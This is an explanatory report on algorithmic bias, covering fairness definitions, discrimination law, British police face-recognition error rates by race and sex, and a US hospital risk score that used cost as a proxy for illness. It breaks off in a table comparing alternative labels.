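# Gender and racial bias in AI systems, and whether AI can be required to be free of it

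## What counts as bias in an AI system, and what it would mean to be free of it

Bias in an AI system is a systematic difference in how the system treats groups of people, or in how often it makes mistakes about them. Most concern is about groups defined by a protected characteristic, a trait such as sex or race on which the law forbids discrimination. A face-matching system may pick out the wrong person more often among Black women than among white men. A program that ranks job applicants may put women below men with the same record. Either can happen without anyone intending it, and without the system receiving anyone's sex or race as an input.

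Governments, public bodies and companies have often responded with a bias-free requirement, a rule or principle that an AI system or its data must contain no bias. Whether anyone can meet such a requirement depends on which of several meanings "bias" has in it. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) call the word "overloaded" in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, a catalogue of the definitions in use.

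### How a model reaches a decision

Developers build most of these systems with machine learning. They collect past cases and have a program find patterns in them, instead of writing out rules themselves. Each case has features, which are facts known when the decision is made, such as a loan applicant's income and credit history. It also has a label, which is the recorded outcome the model is trained to predict, such as whether the borrower repaid. Training adjusts the model until its predictions from the features come close to the labels. The developers then test the model on cases they held back from training, because it can do badly on new cases even if it does well on the ones it was trained on.

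A new applicant has no label yet. The model turns her features into a score, commonly an estimate of how probable the outcome is: a 30% chance, say, that she will default. Somebody still has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags, matches or selects a person. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, place that choice after the model itself is finished. Two banks can run the identical model, refuse everyone above 25% in one case and everyone above 50% in the other, and turn away very different numbers of people. (Systems that write text or draw pictures also learn from existing examples, but they do not end in a yes or a no, which makes their errors harder to count.)

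Take 100 invented borrowers, all of whom received a loan, so that the bank later found out who defaulted.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted. Here it is 20%, because 20 of the 100 people defaulted. The ten people the system flagged who repaid are false positives. The false positive rate is their share of everyone who repaid, 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. The five defaulters the system missed are false negatives, and the false negative rate is their share of everyone who defaulted, 5 out of 20, or 25%. Of the 25 people the system flagged, 15 defaulted, so 60% of its flags were right.

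These percentages have different denominators and matter to different people. Mitchell and colleagues observe that someone who would have repaid cares about her chance of being wrongly refused, which is the false positive rate. The bank knows whom the system flagged but not who will repay, so it cares how often a flag is right. Lowering the threshold catches more of the 20 defaulters but also wrongly flags more of the 80 others, and raising it does the reverse.

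The table also doesn't show differences between groups. Suppose 40 of the 80 people who repaid are women, and eight of the ten false positives are women. The false positive rate is then 20% for women and 5% for men, but the numbers in the table are the same. Detecting the difference requires knowing which borrowers are women.

### Inaccurate data, unequal societies and unlawful discrimination

When statisticians call data biased, they usually mean the data are wrong in a consistent direction. Mitchell and colleagues define statistical bias as a systematic mismatch between the sample used to train a model and the world as it is. The sample may leave some people out, or the measurements may be inaccurate. Their main example comes from American courts, where models predict whether a defendant will commit another crime if released before trial. The data record arrests, because nobody has a record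 of all crimes. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group will look more criminal in the data than it is.

Social bias (also called "societal" or "historical" bias) can be present even when nothing is wrong with the measurements. Mitchell and colleagues imagine that crime could be measured perfectly. The data would then be free of statistical bias, but they would still reflect objectionable social structures, including the way society defines crime. Suresh and Guttag give a milder example, an image search for "CEO". In 2018, women were 5% of the chief executives of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, and people can disagree about whether the search results should match that share. Google changed its results to show more women. No measurement can establish whether that was a correction or a distortion, because the disagreement is about what the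 results are for. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as present wherever a relevant variable depends on a sensitive characteristic "but in principle it should not", and data cannot determine when it should not.

Unlawful discrimination is a legal category that differs from both of these. American courts recognise two forms. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more without sufficient justification. European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) prohibits both on grounds of race and ethnic origin. Under the directive, an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it serves a legitimate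 aim by appropriate and necessary means.

Disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the United States Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power had kept Black employees at a North Carolina plant in the plant's lowest-paid department. When the company ended that policy in 1965, it began requiring a high-school diploma to transfer out of that department, and later accepted passes in two aptitude tests instead. The lower courts found no intention to discriminate, and the Supreme Court did not dispute that finding. It ruled against the company because the requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers and the company had not shown that the requirements were related to job performance.

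Congress later wrote the doctrine into the employment statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, and a claim that reaches trial now has three steps. The claimant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. A practice that produces unequal results can therefore be lawful if the employer has a good enough reason for it.

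How good the employer's reason must be is now disputed. The account of the three steps above comes from *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion issued on 9 June 2026 by the US Justice Department's legal advisers in the Office of Legal Counsel. They call the federal guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. They argue that the guidelines attach liability to effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent, and so press employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. In their view, employers should have to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The opinion does not bind courts. The National Law Review pointed out that it is neither a statute nor a judicial decision and does not change Title VII.

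Under the European directive, direct discrimination requires only that someone receive less favourable treatment on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. A landlord who turned away an ethnic group because of an accurate statistic about late rent would still be breaking the directive. The claim in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias therefore seems too strong. The paper's practical advice, that repairing statistical bias does not automatically cure discrimination, is better supported.

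### Where bias enters

Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers at the same company. One is building a smile detector and notices that it misses more smiles on women's faces. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves because it had been trained on too few examples of them. Her colleague is building a model to predict which job candidates are suitable. He trains it on ratings that human assessors gave to past candidates, and it seldom picks women. He also collects more records of women, but the model doesn't improve because its label is wrong. It is learning to predict what assessors thought of women, and the extra records contain more of the same opinions.

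So the remedy depends on where the bias came in. Suresh and Guttag distinguish six sources and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes nine, but the number depends mostly on how finely one divides them. The seven points below, where bias can come in, are in the order in which developers and users meet them. The ImageNet example is from Suresh and Guttag, the ration shops example is from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, and the examples of grades, arrests and loans draw on Mitchell and colleagues.

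- Choice of task: a university with broad educational aims has a model predict only applicants' future grades, because grades are easy to measure.
- Sampling: about 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, came from the United States and 1% from China.
- Labels: arrests stand in for crimes, so differences in policing turn into differences in predicted crime.
- Features: a credit history that counts only bank loans omits the informal loans that many immigrants have repaid.
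- Threshold: where two groups' scores cluster at different levels, a small change in the cut-off can exclude many people from one group and few from the other.
- Use: Indian ration shops checked identity with fingerprint systems designed in controlled conditions, although many labourers have worn fingerprints, and an operator may treat the machine's rejection as final.
- Feedback: a bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid, so its wrongful refusals are missing from the data for the next model.

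A proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for another, can do harm at two of these points. When used as a label, it can be a poor measure of what the developers care about, as arrests are of crime. When used as a feature, it can carry information about a protected characteristic, as a postcode can about race. In its *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1* (2026), the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, says discrimination can occur through decisions based on such seemingly neutral information.

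Sampling, labels and features are properties of a dataset, but people choose the task, the threshold and how the system is used, and they can choose badly even with flawless data. Testing may not catch these mistakes. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, includes "evaluation bias", which occurs when the test data do not represent the people on whom the system will be used, so a disparity goes unnoticed.

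### The demand for "bias-free data and algorithms"

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, explicitly calls for parliaments to use bias-free AI. In December 2024, the IPU (2024) published guidelines, written with parliamentary staff from many countries, to help parliaments use AI in their own work. The IPU's *About the Guidelines* invites each parliament to adapt them, so they are advisory. The IPU's *Ethical principles* defines fairness as the ability of AI systems not to discriminate or reinforce biases against any individual or group. It concludes that fair decisions "therefore presuppose bias-free data and algorithms", and says parliaments should adopt practices to ensure that there are "no biases in the data" or in the models.

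Taken literally, the inference fails. Bias-free data are not enough for fair decisions, for the reasons just given, and they are not strictly necessary, because developers can get acceptable results from skewed data. Emory and Grossman explain that besides repairing the data, developers can build a fairness goal into training or adjust the system's outputs afterwards. They also warn that each adjustment reflects the developers' own assumptions and can create a new problem elsewhere. The IPU does not hold to the strict version throughout, since the same page repeatedly refers to "minimizing" biases, which is a different and much easier task. Some of its instructions are also hard to make sense of as they stand. For example, it says that parliaments using AI in legislative work should ensure that the data contain no biases regarding party ideology or earlier value judgements. It is unclear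 how they could do this, because a parliament's records consist largely of party members making value judgements.

Australia's government takes nearly the opposite view. Its Digital Transformation Agency (2025) released a technical standard for AI in the public service on 31 July 2025. In *Statement 6*, on managing bias, the agency writes that some biases "play a constructive role", such as affirmative measures for disadvantaged or vulnerable groups. Under the standard, agencies should preserve beneficial biases and minimise the impact of problematic ones. They must identify how bias could affect people, assess its impact and manage it for as long as the system is in service. This includes measuring performance separately for each group, since a cancer detector with 90% accuracy overall may perform poorly for a minority.

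Part of this disagreement is about what "bias" means. The *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) adopts the International Organization for Standardization's definition, under which bias is any "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". By that definition, affirmative measures are a form of bias, and so is much that nobody objects to. Emory and Grossman give the example of autocorrect, which is useful only because it prefers "the" to "teh". A lending model that treated likely defaulters and likely repayers alike would be worthless. A system free of bias in this sense would do nothing. *AI Research*, from the American standards institute NIST, likewise calls bias "not always a negative phenomenon". The IPU presumably means only unfair bias.

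The two wordings do differ in practice, though. If a civil servant finds that a training programme's selection model gives extra weight to applicants from a disadvantaged group, she should remove that weight under the IPU's wording, but under the Australian wording she should first ask whether it is a constructive bias. The Digital Transformation Agency gives her no test for this beyond the example of affirmative measures and a reference to human values and ethical principles. The Australian position is more accurate, but somebody still has to decide which differences in treatment are good.

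A more radical objection is that no bias-free state exists. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), a critique of AI's treatment of people as data, argues that the idea of "fixing" bias assumes "a single correct description of reality" from which biased data deviate. This objection is strong for social bias, as the search for "CEO" showed, but much weaker for a fingerprint reader that fails on worn fingers, because there is a correct answer and the machine gets it wrong. *Automating Ambiguity* also raises a separate worry about what a supposedly bias-free tool is for. A surveillance system that made equally few mistakes about everyone would still be used to watch people, and no version of the bias-free requirement addresses that.

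### Three readings of the requirement

A rule that requires AI to be free of bias can mean that the data contain no bias (the data reading), that the system does not use protected characteristics (the blindness reading), or that results or errors do not differ between groups (the parity reading).

The data reading is closest to the IPU's words, and the European Union's AI Act began with a related demand for error-free data. If "bias" means statistical bias, developers can work towards removing it by sampling more widely and measuring better. They can rarely prove that they have removed it, because they would need the true figures to compare against. Arrest data, for example, is usually used because nobody has the true figures for crime. Even representative data may not be enough. Suresh and Guttag note that if a group makes up 5% of the population, a proportionate sample can still contain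 too few of its members for the model to work well on them. If "bias" includes social bias, better collection cannot help, and almost any accurate record of an unequal society will count as biased.

Blindness, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness", is the easiest to check, since an inspector can read the list of inputs. But Mitchell and colleagues note that a model with many features may be able to predict the protected characteristic well from the rest, so deleting the column for race can leave most of the information in place. Sometimes the model should also take the characteristic into account. Suresh and Guttag mention medicine, where sex and race can matter to understanding a patient's symptoms. And an organisation that holds no data on race cannot find out whether its errors differ by race, which is why the Council of Europe encourages governments to review their rules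 on collecting such data.

Parity has at least three versions. Demographic parity means equal selection rates across groups. Equalised odds means equal false positive and false negative rates, and predictive parity means that a flag is right equally often in each group. Anyone with a table like the one above for each group can calculate all three, but when base rates differ, an imperfect system cannot in general satisfy them all at once. A law that requires "no difference" without naming a measure therefore leaves open the main question of which one a system must satisfy.

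Duke Power's diploma rule is biased under some of these readings and not under others. It was a simple selection system, with one feature and one threshold. It made no use of race, so it passes on blindness. If the school records behind it were accurate, it also passes the statistical version of the data reading. But it fails badly on parity of results. The Court's opinion, on FindLaw, cites 1960 census figures showing that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men, so a Black man was about a third as likely to qualify. (These figures describe the state's population, and rates among the company's applicants may have differed.) The Court attributed the gap to race, because Black people had long received an inferior education in segregated schools, so the rule also fails the data reading if that reading includes social bias.

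Duke Power could have come closer to parity without giving up blindness by dropping the rule. It would have lost little, since white employees hired before the diploma requirement had continued to do the jobs satisfactorily and win promotion. The problem is harder when the feature does predict something the employer needs. Mitchell and colleagues report a mathematical result showing that, in this situation, the decision rule that performs best while selecting equal shares of each group will in general use group membership, both to estimate the scores and to set a separate threshold for each group. Such a rule achieves parity by giving up blindness, and under American law an employer that uses it can be sued. The Office of Legal Counsel relies on the case of the New Haven fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters outperformed the others, because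 it feared a disparate-impact claim. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment, because the department lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

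## Face recognition: unequal error rates in British police searches

Bias is easier to measure in face recognition than in most uses of AI. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so researchers do not have to decide what the right answer would have been in a fairer society.

*Gender Shades* (2018), the study that made the subject prominent, examined a simpler task, guessing from a photograph whether someone is male or female. The computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs on portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, sorted by sex and skin tone. The programs' error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Overall accuracy hid this gap, since Microsoft's program was right about 94% of the time but misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned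 women. Buolamwini and Gebru also found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one standard collection of test photographs and 86% of another, so developers who relied on those collections could easily have missed the problem.

*Gender Shades* prompted NIST to look for similar gaps in face recognition itself, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. NIST's report of December 2019 covered 189 algorithms and about 18 million photographs. False matches, in which the software mistakes two different people for the same person, could be 10 to 100 times as common in one group as in another. *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, gives the same range. False match rates were generally highest for African and East Asian faces and lowest for Eastern European ones.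 Some of the most accurate search algorithms, however, had differences too small for NIST to detect.

NIST has continued testing, and large ratios between groups' error rates persist even in the best systems. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) cites a Federation of American Scientists finding that, in the top-performing system of March 2025, false positives were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. That figure compares two extremes out of many groups. It also does not show how often anyone is misidentified, since two very low error rates can still differ by a factor of 358.

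### The test of the police algorithm

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as one from a doorbell camera, with about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database. Forces run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software scores every stored photograph for its similarity to the suspect's picture and returns the best matches as candidates. If the police set a threshold, it returns only those that score above it.

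The software comes from the company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested it for the government, and the Home Office published the results, *Facial Recognition Technologies*, on 4 December 2025. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black or white).

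In 3,513 searches, the database held another photograph of the volunteer. With no threshold, the software ranked the correct photograph first in all but three of these searches. The problem arose in another 3,914 searches, where the volunteer was not in the database, so any candidate was wrong. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold.

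| Threshold | True matches found | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

(The second column covers all volunteers, and the columns to its right give false positive identification rates.)

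At 0.80, the setting that newspapers and politicians usually quote, a search for a Black woman who is not in the database has a 9.9% chance of returning somebody else. For Black men the rate is 0.4%. Comparing only by race gives 5.5% for Black people, and comparing only by sex gives 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. Neither comparison shows the 9.9% rate for Black women, and New York City's bias audits raise the same difficulty.

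The claim that the software is "100 times" worse for Asian people than for white people (4.0% against 0.04%) is unreliable as a ratio because the white rate is so uncertain. The laboratory gives that rate a standard error, the usual measure of how far chance could have moved a figure, of 0.04 percentage points, which is as large as the rate itself. This is what one would expect if a single white volunteer accounted for every false match in that group. Another false match or two among the white volunteers would have cut the ratio sharply. The difference between the two rates is well supported, since chance would produce one that large less than once in a thousand tests.

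The Home Office and the police have refused to say which threshold they use. But according to the Home Office's summary, the software at its operational setting finds the true match, when there is one, in over 99% of searches. By the laboratory's figures, that rules out thresholds of 0.85 and 0.90 and means the police use about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps are widest. The summary describes these gaps as a greater likelihood of error "in a limited set of circumstances".

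The person at risk from a false match is usually someone whose photograph police took at an earlier arrest and who happens to look like the suspect. The candidates a search returns tend to share the suspect's sex and ethnicity, so the results also depend on whom the police search for. The laboratory calculated the effect at a threshold of 0.70 if searches were made in proportion to arrests. Black women made up 1% of the arrests it counted but would be 9% of the wrongly returned top candidates, while white men made up 69% of the arrests and would be 29% of those candidates. These shares assume the test database, which is evenly balanced, unlike the real one. When the laboratory instead searched for equal numbers from each group, Black women's share rose to 37%. It concluded that the choice of people to search for can matter more than the algorithm's own bias.

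### How one threshold gives unequal errors

Face recognition software converts each face into a list of numbers and scores two faces by how similar their lists are. Developers train it on many photographs of many people, adjusting it until photographs of the same person produce similar lists and photographs of different people produce very different ones. If few of the training photographs show Black women, the software has few examples from which to learn to tell one Black woman from another. It may then produce lists that are too similar for two different Black women, giving them a score that only true matches would get in a better-represented group.

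Police then apply the same threshold to everyone. Raising it makes false matches rarer but can increase the ratio between two groups' error rates. Suppose strangers' scores follow the same bell curve in both groups, except that one group's average is one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation is the typical distance of a score from the average). A threshold one standard deviation above the lower group's average wrongly matches 16% of that group and 50% of the other, about three times the rate. A threshold three standard deviations above that average wrongly matches 0.13% and 2.3%, about 17 times the rate.

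At a match threshold of 0.70, the police algorithm's false positive rate for Black people is about four times the rate for white people. The ratio rises to about ten at 0.75 and well over a hundred at 0.80, while the difference between the rates shrinks from 39 percentage points to 5. Whether raising the threshold makes the system more or less biased therefore depends on whether one uses the ratio or the difference. The difference seems the better guide here, because people in the database are harmed by actual false matches, and a higher threshold produces fewer of those for every group.

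The strictest setting, 0.90, also produces more misses. No group suffers false matches at this threshold, but the software misses 13% of the Black volunteers who are in the database, 9% of the white ones and 2% of the Asian ones, so it still fails the standard of equalised odds. A miss does not harm the suspect, but it may matter to the victim of the crime. Separate thresholds for each group could even out the false matches, but someone would first have to assign a race and a sex to every face, even when the image is blurred.

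The best evidence that training pictures are to blame comes from NIST's 2019 tests, in which algorithms developed in China, unlike most others, made few false matches among East Asian faces. That is consistent with the idea that software does best on the faces most common in its training pictures, but does not prove it. The National Physical Laboratory tested Cognitec's finished product and did not examine how the company trained it. The design of the laboratory's test does rule out two other explanations. The test database held equal numbers from each group, so Black women did not have more lookalikes in it, and the volunteers' photographs were mostly good, so poor CCTV images do not explain the gap.

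### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher match threshold but reversed the order the following month. Wilding and Boffey obtained the council's documents for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, published by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. According to the documents, the higher threshold significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex, but the share of searches returning a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit".

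Those percentages count potential matches, and nobody has published how many of the lost ones were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about seven true matches in a hundred, while the police lost three-quarters of their results. One explanation is that most of the lost candidates were the wrong people, in which case the forces were complaining about losing bad leads. Another is that real crime pictures are so much worse than the volunteers' that many true matches score below a strict threshold. Both probably contributed. Inspectors have since found officers submitting blurred pictures and pictures with several faces in them, and Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that many custody photographs are also too poor for effective matching.

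To find out which explanation matters more, the police would have to record what happened to each candidate. They don't always record that they ran a search, according to CaraComp's account of a November 2026 report by the police inspectorate.

The Home Office's main defence is that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews the result, and both must treat it as intelligence that needs support from other evidence. This safeguard is reasonable in principle, but the laboratory did not test operators' checks, so its figures don't measure how much of the gap those checks remove. They may remove less than hoped, because the wrong candidates operators see are the ones who look most like the suspect. The inspectorate also found that some investigators did not know the results were only intelligence, and that in a few cases officers relied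 on them too heavily, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage.

As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the national database, but that is weak reassurance if the records are incomplete. In March 2026 Lord Alton, chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, wrote to the Home Office about allegations that face recognition errors had led to wrongful arrests of men from ethnic minorities, one of them after the laboratory's findings came out. In the letter, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), he asked how many such arrests there had been and how the Home Office tracks them.

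Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the London police's use of face recognition, questioned the trade-off itself, asking whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". The data protection regulator, the ICO, objected to not being told about the bias. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner said the ICO had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

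### The replacement

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. In December 2025 it expected to begin operational tests early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that the system would be in service that year. The system was delayed, and on 4 November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced that forces could begin to roll it out "from next year". A week later the inspectorate reported that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Cognitec has updated its software several times since it released the 2020 version that the police have.

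The Home Office has made stronger claims about the new algorithm over the same period. The December 2025 summary said police could use it "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that it "has no statistically significant bias". By November 2026 the Home Office was calling it "proven to be highly accurate and without bias".

The earliest wording is closest to the evidence in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). The laboratory repeated its test with the same volunteers. Idemia scores faces on a different scale from Cognitec, and at any threshold from 3052 to 3981 it found every true match and returned no false ones. At looser thresholds, gaps between groups reappear. At 2212, where 2.0% of all searches for absent people return someone, the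 rates are 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women. Cognitec's rates at a roughly comparable setting (0.80, where the overall rate is 2.7%) were 9.9% and 0.1%. The replacement's error rates are therefore much less uneven, and it is far more accurate.

It is unclear whether police will keep to the error-free settings. Lord Alton asks in his letter whether they must, and the Home Office has said only that the findings "will inform" the settings. The case of the raised threshold suggests that forces may press for looser settings if strict ones return few leads from poor pictures.

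Other tests also found this dependence on settings. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reported the laboratory's earlier test of an algorithm from the company NEC. Computer Weekly quotes its finding that false matches became significantly more common among Black people at lower thresholds. The London police cited the study as showing no statistically significant bias, but others have disputed that reading. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* covers a live system, made by the company Corsight, that scans passers-by. It mentions three thresholds and describes the differences as not statistically significant at two of them.

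### What "no statistically significant bias" can exclude

A difference is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. When a test finds no significant difference, there may be none, or the test may have been too small to establish it. The laboratory nevertheless counts a system as "equitable" if its differences are not significant, which makes a smaller test easier to pass. It does acknowledge that fewer volunteers would have made differences harder to detect.

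The phrase can apply even to an algorithm whose measured error rates differ by race. At 0.85, the old algorithm, Cognitec, made false matches in 1.2% of searches for Black women and 0.0% of searches for white women, and the laboratory judged the variation too small to be significant. The Home Office could therefore have said the same about Cognitec's false matches at 0.85 as it says about Idemia's.

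At a threshold of 2010, whether Idemia's false positive rates differ significantly by race or sex also depends on which test is used. The rates were 9.1% for Black women and 3.6% for Black men. The laboratory compared all six combinations of sex and ethnicity at once and found no significant difference (chance would produce that much variation 6.8% of the time). For Cognitec, it had compared Black women directly with Black men. The same comparison for Idemia, calculated from the published averages and standard errors, gives a probability of about 3%, which would count as significant. Comparing all the groups together is a defensible precaution against chance findings, and police do not need to use so loose a threshold.

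At Idemia's best settings there were no false matches, so there are no errors to compare. This result only limits how high the true rate could be. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 independent searches producing no false matches would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so 300 searches without a false match cannot comfortably rule out a rate of 1%. That is 25 times the 0.04% that the old algorithm recorded for white people. In general, dividing three by the number of searches without a false match gives roughly the highest true rate that this test cannot rule out.

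The laboratory ran 3,914 searches, which by this rule limits the overall rate to about 0.08%. Roughly 590 searches used pictures of Black women, which gives a limit of 0.5%. That limit is too low, because the pictures came from only 60 women, with about ten of each. A woman who resembles somebody in the database is likely to do so in several of her pictures, so the searches are not independent trials. If each woman counts once, the limit is about 5%.

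These are the highest rates consistent with the test results, and the likely rate is much lower. Idemia's overall false positive rate falls from 10% at a threshold of 1860 to 1% at 2343. If it kept falling at that pace, about one search in 25,000 would return a wrong candidate at a threshold of 3500. But the real database has about a hundred times as many photographs as the test database, and each is another chance of finding a lookalike. That could raise the rate to nearer one search in 250 at the same threshold. The test also does not show that the remaining errors would fall equally on every group.

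To show that fewer than 0.04% of searches for Black women produce a false match, even in a database the size of the one used in the test, the laboratory would need to run about 7,500 such searches without a false match, ideally each for a different woman.

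## A hospital risk score that used cost to stand for illness

American hospitals and insurers run "care management" programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to score their patients and offer places to those with the highest scores. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. Outside researchers can usually study only a product's results, but Obermeyer's team also had the tool's inputs, the outcome it was trained to predict and the patients' later medical records, so they could trace the bias to its cause.

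### Equal scores, unequal illness

The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software scored them each year using the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically put patients in the top 3% forward for the programme and referred the rest of the top 45% to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

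The researchers found that Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same score. The score therefore did not measure need equally well in both groups, or in statisticians' terms, it was not calibrated across them. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol, kidney function and anaemia. Based on earlier research, the difference in blood sugar alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

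Black patients made up 12% of the sample and about 18% of those selected automatically, but they were so much sicker than the white patients that 18% was still too low. A check for demographic parity, which compares selection rates, would have wrongly suggested that the score favoured them.

### How the bias arose

The hospitals wanted to find the patients who most needed care, but no single number measures how ill someone is. Insurance claims record spending, and sicker people generally cost more to treat. The manufacturer therefore trained the software to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year, as most of the industry did. This seemed reasonable because the programmes were also supposed to save money.

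But spending depends on how much care people receive as well as how ill they are. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Suppose a white man with four conditions will cost $12,000 next year and a Black woman with the same four will cost $10,200. Software that predicts both costs correctly must give her the lower score. To score as high as he does, she would have to be ill enough to cost another $1,800.

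The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Black patients also cost more overall ($8,442 a year, against $7,540 for white patients) because they were sicker. Their costs were lower only in comparison with white patients who were equally ill.

The study did not establish why hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the reasons may include doctors' prejudices, patients' distrust of the health system, and difficulties with transport, work and childcare. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

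This was one product at one hospital, a limitation that *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses. But the manufacturer later found the same pattern in its own national data. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) also found that, among the Americans with the highest medical spending, Black people had slightly higher medical costs than white people but were considerably sicker.

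### Why leaving out race did not help

The software never received the patients' race, so it met the requirement of blindness. It also met the statistical version of the data reading, because the recorded costs were accurate.

Adding race to the inputs would have changed little, because other inputs carried the same information. Past costs already reflected unequal spending. White patients made more outpatient visits (4.9 a year against 4.3), while Black patients made more emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19). Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, which would not have happened if race had held much further information about spending. The economist Charles Manski, in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), cites a later guide in which Obermeyer and others explain that if the label is a biased proxy, the predictions will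 be biased whatever the inputs.

Removing the other inputs as well is seldom practical. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) observes that most data carry some trace of past discrimination, so developers who try to remove every trace must either discard everything or keep biased data.

Removing a few well-chosen inputs can help, however. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used a synthetic version of the hospital's data to train two models to predict cost. One used every available input, including past spending, age, sex and race, and the other used only current health. Whatever the number of places in the programme, the model with fewer inputs found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients. Past spending helps to predict future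 spending, but among people in the same state of health it may be little help in predicting who will become ill. Including it therefore favours people who use a lot of care. This remedy requires developers to judge how each input relates to the outcome they care about, which they often cannot measure.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data. None used race, and they differed only in their labels: total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

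| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

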